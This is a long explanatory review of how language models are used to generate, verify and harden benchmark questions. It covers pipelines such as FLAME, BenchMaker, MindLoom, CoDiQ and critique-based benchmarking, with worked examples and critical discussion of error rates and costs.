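The designer's instructions specify a level in Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education research that ranks mental tasks in the order remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Suppose that, under a clinical guideline, patients with severe kidney disease must not take a certain drug. A question at the lowest level asks which patients must avoid the drug. A question at the applying level describes a patient, gives blood results without naming the disease, and asks for a treatment. Both answers rest on the same sentence in the guideline,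 but for the second the solver must also recognise the disease and realise that the rule is relevant.

In early trials, FLAME's easy and medium questions mostly asked for definitions and did little to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Islam and colleagues therefore kept only questions labelled hard, at the four levels from applying to creating. They also found that a model asked directly for a question often produced one only superficially connected to the chapter. So the designer first draws up a solution graph, in which each node is an intermediate result and each arrow is an operation leading from one result to the next. The designer is instructed to include at least four to six steps, ideas from different parts of the chapter, and a tempting wrong path. It then writes a question whose solution follows the graph.

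One question, from a chapter of Ivo Welch's *Corporate Finance*, concerns a firm with the following claims on its assets:

- $150 million in unpaid bills from suppliers
- $50 million in short-term loans and $150 million in long-term loans
- $50 million in deferred liabilities that aren't loans
- $100 million in preferred shares
- 15 million common shares at $20 each
- 200,000 convertible bonds, each exchangeable for 50 common shares

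All the bondholders exchange their bonds for shares, and the firm's total value stays the same. The solver must find the ratio of total liabilities to assets and the ratio of financial debt to capital (financial debt plus equity).

The graph has nine nodes. The common shares are worth $300 million, and the bonds are worth 200,000 × 50 × $20 = $200 million. Adding the other claims gives total assets of $1,000 million. After the exchange, the bonds are equity, so liabilities are $400 million and the first ratio is 40%. Only the loans, $200 million, are financial debt. Equity is $600 million, so the second ratio is 200/(200 + 600) = 25%.

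Each wrong option corresponds to a recognisable mistake. Still counting the bonds as debt gives 60% and 50%, treating preferred shares as debt gives 50% and 37.5%, and treating all liabilities as financial debt gives 40% and 40%. The fifth option is always "None of the above".

This is a good exam question, and someone without training in finance would probably get it wrong. But the difficulty is knowing which claims count as debt. The rest is addition and division, so someone with the chapter open could work it out in a few minutes. The same is true of a machine-learning example about attention, the operation that lets a language model weigh earlier words. The solver multiplies small matrices by hand, and one wrong option is the result of letting a word attend to a later one.

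A question can require more steps without requiring deeper reasoning. One personal finance question asks how many roulette tables an investor should spread $100,000 over to reach a given risk of loss, and what correlation between two assets gives a portfolio the same risk. The two parts are unrelated. The solver does two standard calculations, which give 396 tables and a correlation of −0.5625, and picks the option that contains both numbers. Each number appears in two of the four numerical options, but only one option has both, so a shrewd test-taker could guess the answer without calculating anything.

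### Checking FLAME's answers

After the first draft, the designer adds missing information to the question, removes unnecessary words and deletes references to the book. The verifier checks that each step of the solution follows, that exactly one option matches the result and that the chapter supports the question. If a question fails the final check, the designer can try to repair it up to three times.

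Islam and colleagues instruct the verifier not to solve the problem from scratch, arguing that following a written solution is easier and more reliable. That is generally true, but a reader who follows someone else's reasoning can also accept its mistakes. In the end, the verifier rejected only 8 of 2,080 drafts. The search for duplicates removed 151, including 104 of about 790 in corporate finance.

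Two experts, one with a doctorate in machine learning and one studying for a doctorate in finance, then solved a random sample of the problems themselves. They found wrong answer keys for 3 of 100 machine-learning problems and none of 102 finance problems. All three errors were missing or misapplied constants in a theorem or bound, which are easy to overlook in an otherwise sound derivation. The experts also examined 88 problems that Gemini or Claude had answered differently from the key, and found that the key was wrong in only two.

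These are good results for generated questions. Islam and colleagues compare them with published error rates of 5% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 6.5% for MMLU. The machine learning comparison is inconclusive because three errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. The finance result is stronger, but it depends on one doctoral student's judgement.

### Twenty-eight cents a problem, and 24 minutes to check it

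FLAME produced 1,854 problems from 84 chapters of five textbooks for $514.76 in model fees, or about 28 cents per problem. Experts spent 118 hours checking 290 of the problems, about 24 minutes on each. At an illustrative $50 an hour, checking one problem would cost $20, some 70 times as much as generating it. Islam and colleagues checked only a sample, and they write that "expert validation remains necessary". Automation has removed most of the writing, but checking the whole benchmark would still take about 750 hours, or months of expert work.

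The scores show how demanding the problems are. These are averages over the four levels of Bloom's taxonomy, from the results that Islam and colleagues report:

| Model | Machine learning | Corporate finance | Personal finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 82% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84% | 69% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73% | 68% | 49% |

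Gemini wrote the questions, so its near-perfect score may partly reflect familiarity with its own way of posing problems. But Claude and GPT-5.4 also do well, and the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini comes close to GPT-5.4 in machine learning and equals it in personal finance. GPT-5.4 may have had little opportunity to reason, since it wrote about 740 tokens per problem, compared with about 2,100 for GPT-4.1-mini. FLAME separates small open models from large commercial ones well, but the top-scoring models have little room to improve on it.

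Elsewhere in the paper, Islam and colleagues make the questions look harder. They define difficulty as the best model's error rate and report 28%, 32% and 50% for the three subjects. These figures don't match Gemini's scores but are very close to Qwen3-32B's error rates, so the comparison probably includes only open models.

The labels from Bloom's taxonomy don't predict difficulty either. In machine learning, Claude scored 87% on questions about applying a method and 88% on those labelled as creating something. Choosing one of five options seems unlikely to test creation, and the label may describe the question's wording better than the work it requires.

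### Measuring coverage

Hand-written benchmarks often have many questions on some topics and none on others. To measure how evenly a benchmark covers its subject, Islam and colleagues use normalised entropy. If a share *p*ᵢ of the questions belongs to competency *i*, and there are *N* competencies, then

coverage = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *N*.

The value is 1 if every competency has the same number of questions and 0 if one competency has them all. With 40 questions on four competencies, ten on each gives 1, whereas 37 on one and one on each of the others gives 0.25. FLAME scores 0.98 in machine learning, 0.997 in corporate finance and 0.96 in personal finance. The machine-learning questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, score 0.81, and those in Humanity's Last Exam score 0.68.

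FLAME was bound to do well on this measure because it generates a set number of questions per chapter, and the chapters largely define the competencies. Humanity's Last Exam has only 21 questions in the comparison, so its value would be just 0.83 even if each question covered a different one of FLAME's 40 topics. The measure also doesn't show whether ten questions on a chapter cover ten ideas or repeat one.

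Covering topics evenly still helps someone choosing a model for a particular job, because every topic gets its own score. But these scores can rest on very few questions. The results for algorithmic stability, a branch of learning theory, are all multiples of one eleventh, so the topic evidently has 11 questions, each worth about nine percentage points. Gemini's 91% to 73% lead over GPT-5.4 on that topic is a difference of two questions.

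### From a professional syllabus to exam questions

In some professions, an official body sets out what a qualified person must know. Schmidt, at the Technical University of Applied Sciences in Cologne, starts from the syllabus of the International Actuarial Association. Actuaries calculate the risks that insurers and pension funds carry. The syllabus lists more than a hundred things they should be able to do, so it shows what experts think is worth testing, but it doesn't contain the answers.

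ActuBench takes its source material from Wikipedia. A model turns each learning objective into a search, a cheaper model condenses the articles into notes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a question, an answer and a justification. OpenAI's o3 then checks for factual errors, missing assumptions and interpretations that would make another answer defensible. If o3 finds a fault, Claude has one attempt to fix it. The wrong options go through a similar cycle of checking and repair.

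The verifier objected to more than three in five drafts. About 15% of the items still had an objection after repair, and Schmidt marks these but doesn't discard them. The verifier can also be wrong, so an objection doesn't prove there is an error. Still, the figures suggest that a fluent first draft from a strong model often isn't fit to use without repair.

Schmidt tested 50 models on the 100 multiple-choice questions that had proved hardest. An open model with 120 billion parameters answered 97% of them correctly, within one question of the best score, and Google's Gemma 4, running on a consumer graphics card, scored 85%. If these are the hardest questions in the pool, the pool is too easy to measure actuarial expertise in current models. Using Wikipedia as the source may be part of the reason. The question writer must use only knowledge it can trace to the Wikipedia notes, and an encyclopedia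 explains what a reserve is but doesn't cover the awkward cases an actuary meets when setting one.

A second set of 100 questions had no answer options, and an LLM judge compared each reply with the answer key. The models ranked differently on this set, which Schmidt attributes to the help that options give. That is plausible, since a model can rule out some options or work backwards from them. But the two sets contain different questions, which may explain part of the change.

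### Hiding the evidence from the solver

The K2 team wanted difficult science questions for training its models, but its methods would also work for building a benchmark. It collected full-text documents by searching the web for topics relevant to existing benchmarks and then following the reference lists of scholarly papers. Two pipelines turned these documents into questions.

In the first pipeline, a model extracts short pieces of evidence, such as a theorem, an experimental result or a definition, each with exact quotations. In a second step, a model writes a question from evidence in one document or several related ones, following a set pattern such as applying a theorem to a specific case. If the evidence doesn't suit the pattern, the model returns nothing. With each question, it must also write a solution plan and explain why no shortcut reaches the answer, but the solver sees only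 the question.

Automatic checks reject a question if the plan has too few steps, uses too little evidence or includes steps that the answer doesn't depend on. They also reject questions that refer to text the solver isn't given, and answers copied from the evidence. These rules exclude plain lookup, but they are applied to a plan that the generator wrote, and a model can describe a simple problem in many steps. FLAME's graph for two ratios, for example, has nine nodes.

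The second pipeline measures difficulty directly. A model writes a batch of questions, a smaller model tries to answer them without the source, and the first model then writes a harder batch. *K2-Horizon* reports that in early tests, just asking for hard questions had little effect. Telling the first model which questions the smaller one had solved helped, as did making it consider whether an expert could answer from general knowledge alone, but the paper gives no figures for the size of the effect.

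The smaller model then answers each question twice, once with the supporting passage and once without it. There are four possible outcomes:

| With the passage | Without the passage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | General knowledge is enough |
| Right | Wrong | The passage supplies something the model lacked |
| Wrong | Right | The passage misled the model, or it guessed correctly |
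| Wrong | Wrong | The question needs more reasoning, or it is faulty |

The K2 team considers questions in the second row the most valuable, because the source supports the answer and general knowledge isn't enough to find it. That is a sensible choice for training but a doubtful one for testing expertise. The question about the hummingbird's tendons in Humanity's Last Exam would probably fall into this row, since a model with the right page could read off the number. An untrained reader shouldn't be able to answer an expert-level question, even with the source pages, so if the smaller model stands in for that reader, expert-level questions belong in the last row. Questions with wrong answer keys also end up there. A stronger model could help tell the two apart by solving the good questions, but if it fails too, someone has to check the answer independently.

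Hiding the source can also leave a question without a definite answer. A question about a product's calorie content may be clear alongside its source page, but without that page, the answer may depend on which version of the product is meant. The K2 team had this problem when generating short factual questions for another dataset. It used a model to find answers that depended on one source or date, and changed the correct response to those questions to "I don't know". A benchmark maker would instead have to add the missing details or drop the question.

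Questions that require several documents are harder to answer by simple lookup, but a generator can easily claim that a question needs several when one is enough. For a dataset of questions about long documents, the K2 team therefore tried to answer each question from each required document alone and rejected it if any attempt succeeded. This test, together with checks for correctness and ambiguity, accepted about 48,000 examples and rejected 145,000. A typical accepted question asks the solver to rank several companies by a figure that each reports in its own filing. Finding and comparing these figures takes more patience than expertise.

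## Making generated questions harder

As the K2 team found, simply asking a language model for hard questions has little effect. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a short description of a test and asked for questions at stated levels of difficulty. They then compared those levels with the error rates of 21 models. The rank correlation was 0.12 in mathematics and 0.04 in language understanding, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People may not be much better at rating difficulty, since the human labels in MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems, had a correlation of only 0.18 with the same models' errors.

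The generated questions also had a narrower vocabulary than those in MATH, and many had wrong answers in their answer keys. OpenAI's o3-mini, used as a judge, scored the keys 0.69 for correctness, on a scale where MATH scores 1.

The team's generator, BenchMaker, addresses each of these weaknesses. To increase variety, it gives each question random attributes, writes five candidates and keeps the one whose vocabulary differs most from its examples. To improve correctness, the model checks each part of an item while writing it, then answers the finished question several times. If its most common answer differs from the answer key, it compares the two worked solutions and chooses one. In mathematics, these checks raised the correctness score from 0.66 to 0.99. They also cut the error rate on the hardest questions from 55% to 43%, so part of the apparent difficulty had come from wrong answer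 keys.

To control difficulty, BenchMaker counts how often the model fails a question instead of asking the model to rate it. In language understanding, this raised the correlation between the difficulty estimates and the 21 models' errors from 0.09 to 0.42. BenchMaker then gives the model the hardest questions so far, along with a list of ways to make problems harder, and prompts it to write a harder one. The error rate on the hardest mathematics questions rose to 65%, the same as for MATH, while the correctness score fell to 0.92. Yuan and colleagues checked 80 finished items by hand and found six faulty, of which the LLM judge had detected only three.

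### Five sources of difficulty

An error rate doesn't show why models fail. Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026), in *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, print a question that Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote: what remainder does 7^100 leave on division by 25? Since 7^2 is 49, one less than 50, 7^4 leaves a remainder of 1, and so does 7^100. There are at least five ways to make this question harder:

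| Source of difficulty | Harder version | What would remove the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic load | Divide by 9,973 instead of 25 | A calculator |
| Length | Put the question after ten pages about a warehouse | Cutting the irrelevant pages |
| Obscurity | Replace 100 with the number of tendons in the hummingbird question | Supplying the number |
| Trick wording | Ask about −7^100, which means −(7^100) and leaves a remainder of 24 | Adding the brackets |
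| Depth of reasoning | Ask for how many whole numbers *n* from 1 to 10^30 the difference 7^*n* − *n* is a multiple of 25 | A hint about the method |

The calculation for the last version is easy, but only after the solver notices two cycles. The remainders of 7^*n* repeat every 4 numbers and those of *n* repeat every 25, so the whole pattern repeats every 100. Each block of 100 contains four solutions, which gives 4 × 10^28 in total.

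All five versions could raise a benchmark's error rate by the same amount, but only the last tests for better reasoning. One way to tell them apart, shown in the right-hand column, is to remove one source of difficulty and see whether scores recover. EternalMath did this for arithmetic by giving GPT-5.2 a Python interpreter, which barely helped. Few methods for making questions harder include such a test.

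### Combining skills

A model has several chances to fail on a question that needs several steps. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will solve 77% of five-step problems and 60% of ten-step problems, whether each step is an addition or an insight.

*AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*, by Vedant Shah and colleagues, describes a method in which, according to Fu and colleagues, a model extracts a list of skills from the MATH dataset and then writes new problems that combine them. The list has separate entries for "arithmetic operations", "arithmetic skills", "basic arithmetic" and "basic arithmetic operations", so a problem that combines two entries can involve only one skill. Combining two different skills does not guarantee a hard problem either. When Fu and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 for problems combining geometry and algebra, one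 of the results was to find the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 8 and 15 centimetres.

*MINDLOOM* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes its combinations from the solutions of existing hard problems. The system cuts a written solution into pairs of steps and begins with the last pair. DeepSeek V3.2 writes an easy question that supplies all the earlier results and needs only those last steps. It then removes one supplied result at a time, so the solver must work it out. For each removal, it records a "thought mode", a description of the knowledge and reasoning that the solver now needs.

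In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The problem is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, including two in the colour she gave him. The bags match only if he returns one of those two, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. In the easy version, the question describes the six balls, and the solver only has to find the chance of drawing that colour. Removing information in four steps leads back to the original question. Every version has the same answer and the same final division, so all of the added difficulty is in working out what to divide. The harder versions require deeper reasoning, but still only at school level.

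To make a new problem, MindLoom starts from one of the easy questions and adds up to three thought modes from its collection. It finds the 20 that best match the question and picks one at random, favouring those with a high score:

score = 0.65 × similarity + 0.35 × tanh(log(1 + *r*)).

Here *r* is a reasoning type's share of the collection divided by its share of the additions so far. The tanh term is 0.60 if the two shares are equal and 0.88 if the type's share of the additions is only a third of its share of the collection, so underrepresented types get a better chance.

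One new problem began with the equation −0.1λ = −0.05, where λ is the extra return that investors receive per unit of risk. The solver had to find λ and use it to calculate a risk-free interest rate of 2%. MindLoom first removed the equation, so that the solver had to derive it from two others, and then removed the numbers from those two. Finally, it required the solver to derive the general relationship between risk and return using the calculus of random processes. This last change may not make the problem harder for someone who remembers the relationship, because they can skip the derivation and marking only the final number won't reveal that. The first change came from the problem's own solution, so it partly rebuilt the problem that MindLoom had taken apart.

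DeepSeek also judges whether each addition makes sense, and it rejected 32% of them. For example, it rejected adding nested square roots to a triangle question whose answer is simply 24/25. Every rejection came at the first addition to a question. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that later additions stay coherent, but DeepSeek may just be less likely to reject additions to a question it has already rewritten. The instructions require every added condition to play a part in the solution, which guards against additions that only make a question longer.

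MindLoom starts from 58,526 problems in 16 existing datasets, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, so it depends on the work of expert question writers.

### Revising a question until it is hard enough

*CoDiQ* (Peng, Xu et al., 2026) starts with an easy question and prompts a model up to eight times to make it harder. The prompt suggests six strategies, including adding constraints, reversing the problem, multiplying the number of cases and disguising a theorem. After each round, the system estimates the new question's difficulty, and another model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether it can be solved. The loop stops if a question is rated easier than the previous one or judged unsolvable, and the system keeps the questions up to that point.

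For example, reversing the remainder question might give "For how many *n* up to 1,000 does 7^*n* leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 25?" The answer is 250, because every fourth number works. The next round could produce the version with 7^*n* − *n*, and the one after that might ask for the smallest *n* that makes 7^*n* a multiple of 25. No such *n* exists, because a power of 7 never has 5 as a factor. Peng and colleagues call questions like this "fake hard", and the solvability check is meant to catch them.

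The team estimated difficulty in two ways. ByteDance's Doubao model ranked the questions by how hard they seemed, and a small network predicted from the internal activity of Qwen3-8B whether a model would answer correctly. The team compared the six strategies with a plain request for harder questions, using nine models as writers. With the strategies, all nine reasoned at much greater length while writing. Doubao ranked the questions as harder for eight of them, but the network's estimate rose for only three. The extra reasoning evidently produces questions that look harder, but it is much less clear that models fail them more often.

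Human reviewers found the finished questions harder than those in AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They judged a little over 82% of the finished questions solvable, so almost a fifth may have been faulty despite passing the automatic check.

Having models attempt a question gives better evidence of its difficulty than having one rank it. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop built at Meta that tests questions this way. The model Kimi K2.6 reads a computer science paper and writes some background, a question, a reference answer and a rubric with about 13 weighted criteria. A small model with 4 billion parameters and a large one with 397 billion then attempt the question three times each, seeing the background but not the paper. Kimi marks their answers, and the loop accepts the question if the large model averages at least 65%, the small one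 averages less than 50%, and the gap is at least 20 points. Otherwise, Kimi receives a report on what went wrong and tries a different angle.

This rule selects questions that separate the large model from the small one, whereas failure filtering selects only for difficulty. When Kimi wrote questions in a single attempt, the small and large models scored almost the same, 68% and 70%. On the questions that the loop accepted, they scored 46% and 77%, although the rule guarantees much of that gap. Accepted questions took 6.6 rounds on average, and 80% of the unsuccessful rounds failed because the small model did too well. The loop produced about 2,800 accepted questions from more than 10,000 papers, and a final quality check reduced these to 1,300.

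Kimi's early questions tended to call for a general summary. Its later ones were about particular steps of an algorithm, numerical claims, or what happened when the researchers removed a component. Kulikov and colleagues say that answering these requires following the paper's argument, but the solvers don't have the paper. The large model could be ahead because it reasons better or because it has memorized more of the research literature, and the gap doesn't show which.

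An automatic search for better instructions went further, raising the share of questions that met a similar set of criteria from 62% to 80%. It did this partly by adding a rule that a question is too easy if a solver could answer it without reading the specific paper. Because that rule favors questions about obscure information, giving both models the paper would be a simple way to find out how much of the gap comes from reasoning.

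### Aiming at a known weakness

A generator can write questions similar to those a model gets wrong, rather than making questions harder in general. Fu and colleagues at the University of Chicago tried this by having Llama-3.3-70B attempt each MATH problem five times. They kept only the problems it failed every time, since a single failure might be due to chance.

Other models then proposed hypotheses about which mathematical concepts Llama was weak on, and GPT-4.1-mini's were the most accurate. Each hypothesis could mention only concepts from one of five lists, which ranged from seven broad subjects to long catalogues of narrow skills. A program called Hypogenic scored each hypothesis by how often it correctly predicted whether Llama's answer was right. Llama then wrote new problems on the supposedly weak areas. The team removed flawed problems, obtained answers from three stronger models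 (DeepSeek-R1, o3 and GPT-5), and checked the answers by comparing them across models and by hand. The team tested two hypotheses for each list, with 20 problems per hypothesis.

The most successful hypothesis was that Llama fails on modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), divisibility and properties of integers. Llama solved 45% of the new problems on these subjects, compared with 77% of MATH. Fu and colleagues conclude that a more accurate hypothesis leads to harder problems. The scores in their appendix don't bear this out when one compares hypotheses from different lists:

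| Concepts in the hypothesis | Accuracy of the hypothesis | New problems that Llama solved |
|---|---|---|
| Function evaluation and composition | 82.31% | 90% |
| Modular arithmetic, divisibility, integer properties | 82.27% | 45% |
| Spatial reasoning and geometric theorems | 82.26% | 60% |
| Linear equations and systems | 82.00% | 95% |
| Function evaluation and basic transformations | 79.38% | 55% |
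| Integer arithmetic | 78.75% | 95% |

The top two hypotheses are almost equally accurate, but Llama solved twice as many problems for one as for the other. Within each list, the more accurate of the two tested hypotheses always produced harder problems, but in two of the five lists the difference was a single problem. The team says it tested the two most accurate hypotheses from each list, although the list that produced the 45% result contains an untested hypothesis with 82.63% accuracy.

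Across all ten sets, Llama solved 78.5% of the problems, slightly more than its score on MATH. Only four of the ten sets were harder than MATH. Telling a model to write problems about a suspected weakness is therefore not enough to make them hard.

Twenty problems are too few to establish much about any one hypothesis. Solving nine of them gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 66%. If Llama's true success rate on such problems were 77%, it would solve nine or fewer about once in 500 tries, so the drop is probably real even though the team tested ten sets. But the size of the drop is very uncertain, since the difference between 45% and 60% is only three problems. The 77% also comes from Meta's own tests, and different test settings could explain part of the gap.

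The accuracy scores are also hard to interpret. Fu and colleagues describe the input to Hypogenic as the set of failed problems. If the input included no solved problems, a high score would mean only that a concept is common among the failures. The concept could be equally common among the problems that Llama solves.

These problems are far from expert level. The question about 7^100 is one of the printed examples for the modular arithmetic hypothesis. Another asks for the remainder when *p*^*q* + *q*^*p* is divided by 12, where *p* and *q* are primes whose product is 35. The primes are 5 and 7, and the remainder is 0. A third asks how many six-digit numbers have digits that add up to a multiple of 7, which mostly takes laborious counting. One of the geometry examples begins "With reference to Problem 7" and is ill-posed on its own.

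Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may not be the cause of a failure. Llama might have failed because of the question's wording, the length of the solution or the lack of some secondary skill. They suggest using the same method to test hypotheses about wording and length, but leave that for later work.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSEVAL*, do more to separate the causes. They took 4,100 questions from existing datasets about texts, tables and networks of facts, and collected 449 that GPT-5.2 had answered wrongly. For each failure, GPT-5.2 fills in a "difficulty card" with the step where the reasoning went wrong and the feature of the question that triggered the mistake. In their example, the model has to work out which of two plans is cheaper per month. The table lists one price per month and the other per year, and the model compares them without converting.

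The generator then invents a new source with fictional names and the same trap. Suppose plan P1 costs $12 a month and plan P2 costs $120 a year. P2 is cheaper, at $10 a month, but a careless reader will choose P1. Since neither plan exists, a model can't answer from memory.

Other failures happen because the model lacks a fact that the source doesn't provide, such as the maximum channel width of Wi-Fi 7 (320 megahertz). The generator then keeps the source and writes a new question that combines the missing fact with something in the source. Chen and colleagues report these knowledge questions separately from the reasoning questions, so that failures caused by obscure facts aren't scored together with failures of reasoning.

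The resulting benchmark has 1,929 items. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 46% according to the paper's results table and 48% according to its body text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 81% on reasoning about tables, but no model exceeded 28% on reasoning about texts. Annotators nevertheless judged 98% of the text questions they sampled to be answerable from the source, and all of them to be unambiguous. The low score may be partly due to marking, which required replies to match the answer key exactly.

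The team also removed parts of its method one at a time. Without invented sources, DeepSeek V3.2's score on text reasoning rose from 14% to 60%, which suggests that models rely on memory when they can. Without the error analysis, its score on all the text questions rose from 15% to 69%, and annotators found the intended difficulty in only 48% of the items they checked, down from 94%. This is the best evidence in these studies that a generator can reproduce a particular kind of difficulty. But the source datasets test general knowledge and careful reading, so the result doesn't show that the method works for expert questions.

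In *ProEval*, a Google DeepMind study, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to predict which questions a model will fail. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown value from similar cases and measures the uncertainty of the estimate. The program selects existing questions that the tested model will probably fail, preferring those with the most uncertain predictions. It gives these to Gemini 3 Pro as examples, with instructions to identify what they have in common and write a harder question on a given topic. The tested model attempts the new question, the program updates its predictions, and the cycle repeats.

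Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% of the school mathematics problems from this process, compared with 7% of those that Gemini 3 Pro wrote without guidance. The choice of examples mattered most. In a version without set topics, the failure rate was 28% with well-chosen examples and 6% with random examples and the same instructions. The advantage was much less consistent for yes-or-no questions that need background knowledge, where the failure rate was 30% for unguided questions and ranged from 26% to 40% across four versions of the method.

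ProEval doesn't try to establish why the questions are hard, and some of the apparent failures could be errors in the answer key. Four of the researchers solved 80 of the questions themselves and found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers were correct for 90% of them. They could do this because the questions were at school level.

### Questions for training and questions for testing

CoDiQ and MindLoom are designed to produce training data. Autodata is also meant for benchmarks, but its experiments are about training. Faulty questions are a bigger problem in a benchmark than in training data. A model can still learn from a collection with some faulty questions, but if 18% of a benchmark's questions had no solution, a perfect model could earn only 82% of the marks by solving them correctly.

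Training questions must also be at the right level for the model being trained. Kulikov and colleagues use a method that compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones, so the model learns almost nothing if every attempt scores zero. Kimi's first drafts of legal questions, written from court opinions, had this problem. The small model averaged 16% on them and the large one 72%. The loop made the questions easier, which raised the small model's average to 28% and narrowed the gap from 56 points to 42. The first drafts might have been better for a benchmark, since they separated the two models more clearly.

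Success in training is only indirect evidence that questions would work in a test. After training on the revised legal questions, the small model scored 44% on a separate legal benchmark, compared with 38% after training on the first drafts. The revised questions were better for training, but a question can be useful for training even if its rubric misses good answers or it is difficult only for small models.

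The difference is greatest for questions that no model solves. Shen and colleagues use "frontier-level" to mean that current models can't reliably solve a problem in three attempts, not that it matches the quality of expert-written questions. Their solver got about half of the generated questions right on all three attempts, about 15% on one or two, and about a third on none. The team dropped this last group from the training data because they had no correct solutions for the model to learn from. These could be the most valuable questions in a benchmark, but only after a specialist had checked the answer keys.

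## Letting models set and contest each other's questions

If no model can solve a generated question, a specialist has to find out whether the question is hard or its answer key is wrong. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* what testers can do when specialists can't tell. They call this the "post-comprehension regime", and any one of four conditions is enough for it: people can't reliably write questions that the best models find difficult, can't check a proposed reference answer, can't assess a whole solution, or can't tell a hard question from an ill-posed one.

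In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, models write the questions, answer them and look for errors in each other's answers. There is no answer key, so an answer counts as correct if nobody has shown that it is wrong. People only settle disputes about particular errors.

### Evidence of a single error

The method relies on the fact that refuting a wrong answer is often easier than finding the right one. One published sample question, generated by GPT-3.5, is in effect to find which polynomials with whole-number coefficients have some power that is a multiple of *x*² − 4. Suppose a model answers that *x* − 2 is one of them. A critic can refute this just by setting *x* to −2. Every multiple of *x*² − 4 is then zero, but *x* − 2 equals −4, and no power of −4 is zero. A reader can check this without knowing the right answer, which is that only the multiples of *x*² − 4 have such a power.

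Marro and colleagues call this kind of evidence a witness of error. A valid witness proves that an answer is wrong, and someone can check it by reading only a small part of the answer. Other examples are a test case that makes a program fail and a slip in one line of algebra. If nobody produces a witness, the answer may still be wrong.

A critique consists of a claim and a witness to support it. There are three kinds:

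- **Incorrectness:** the answer contains a specific error.
- **Ill-posedness:** the question itself is faulty. The witness might be two reasonable readings that lead to different answers.
- **Obscurity:** the answer leaves out or obscures a step, so nobody can check it with reasonable effort.

Without the third kind, a model could protect a mistake by burying it in an unreadable proof.

### From question to verdict

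The procedure has six steps:

1. A model writes a question and its own solution.
2. All the other models look for faults in both. A single successful critique removes the question.
3. The other models answer the questions that survive. A model that fails to produce an answer loses to the question's author.
4. The author either accepts each answer or submits a critique of it.
5. The author and the solver debate the alleged error, with up to five turns each.
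6. All the models except those two vote on the critique. A unanimous verdict stands. Otherwise, people decide, using the claim, the witness and the debate.

The solver wins if the author accepts the answer or the critique fails, and the author wins if the critique succeeds. The second step stops a model from winning with impossible questions. It also means that the method can't produce a question that is too hard for all the participating models.

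One published dispute is about an operator with an infinite list of eigenvalues. A model correctly stated when the sum of their squares is finite, but called the square root of that sum the "trace norm". The trace norm is the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values. If the only eigenvalues were 3 and 4, the square root would be 5 and the trace norm would be 7. Anyone can settle this dispute by looking up the definition, without following the rest of the answer.

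The solver conceded the point, and every judge except GPT-3.5 upheld the critique. GPT-3.5 voted for the solver even though its reasoning called the critique valid, so the case went to a person. The judges are instructed to treat a concession as confirmation that the critic is right, so a solver that concedes too readily can lose even when its answer is correct.

### Rating solvers and authors together

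A raw percentage of wins would be unfair because no model answers its own questions, so the model that wrote the hardest set never faces it. Marro and colleagues therefore estimate the solvers' strength and the questions' difficulty together, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate competitors from the results of their matches.

Let β be a solver's strength and θ a question's difficulty. The model gives the solver a weight of e^β and the question a weight of e^θ, and the solver's chance of winning is its share of the total weight:

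P(correct) = e^β / (e^β + e^θ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − θ)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^β gives the second form, which is the logistic function of β − θ. It rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when strength and difficulty are equal.

Some authors write harder questions than others, but each author's questions also vary. The model therefore splits difficulty into the author's strength α and a residual δ for the particular question, so θ = α + δ and

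P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ)).

Suppose a solver has strength 1.2, the author has strength 0.4, and the question is slightly harder than the author's average, with a residual of 0.3. Since 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, the solver's chance of answering correctly is 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 62%. A solver with strength 0.2 would have a 38% chance on the same question. If the residual were −0.3 instead, the first solver's chance would be 75%.

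A program finds the strengths and residuals that best fit all the wins and losses, with a penalty for extreme values. Without the penalty, a solver that never lost would have infinite strength. Adding the same number to every solver's and author's strength doesn't change any prediction, so the team sets the average solver strength to zero.

Author strength covers two skills, writing hard questions and finding errors in answers. An answer may survive because the question was easy or because the author missed an error. The result looks the same in both cases, so the two skills can't be rated separately. An author that writes hard questions but overlooks mistakes will seem to write easy ones.

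### Eight models and 44 fields of mathematics

Marro and colleagues tested eight models, the oldest from 2022 and the newest from December 2025. Each model had up to five attempts to write a valid question in each of 44 fields of mathematics, and the other seven models were to answer it. The plan was for 352 questions and 2,464 answers, but only 271 questions were kept, which left 1,897 pairings of a question with a model answering it.

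The team later had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, mark the answers:

| Model | Fields with a valid question | Answers that GPT-5.4 judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 44 | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44 | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 39.1% |
| Phi-4 | 15 | 31.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 15.7% |

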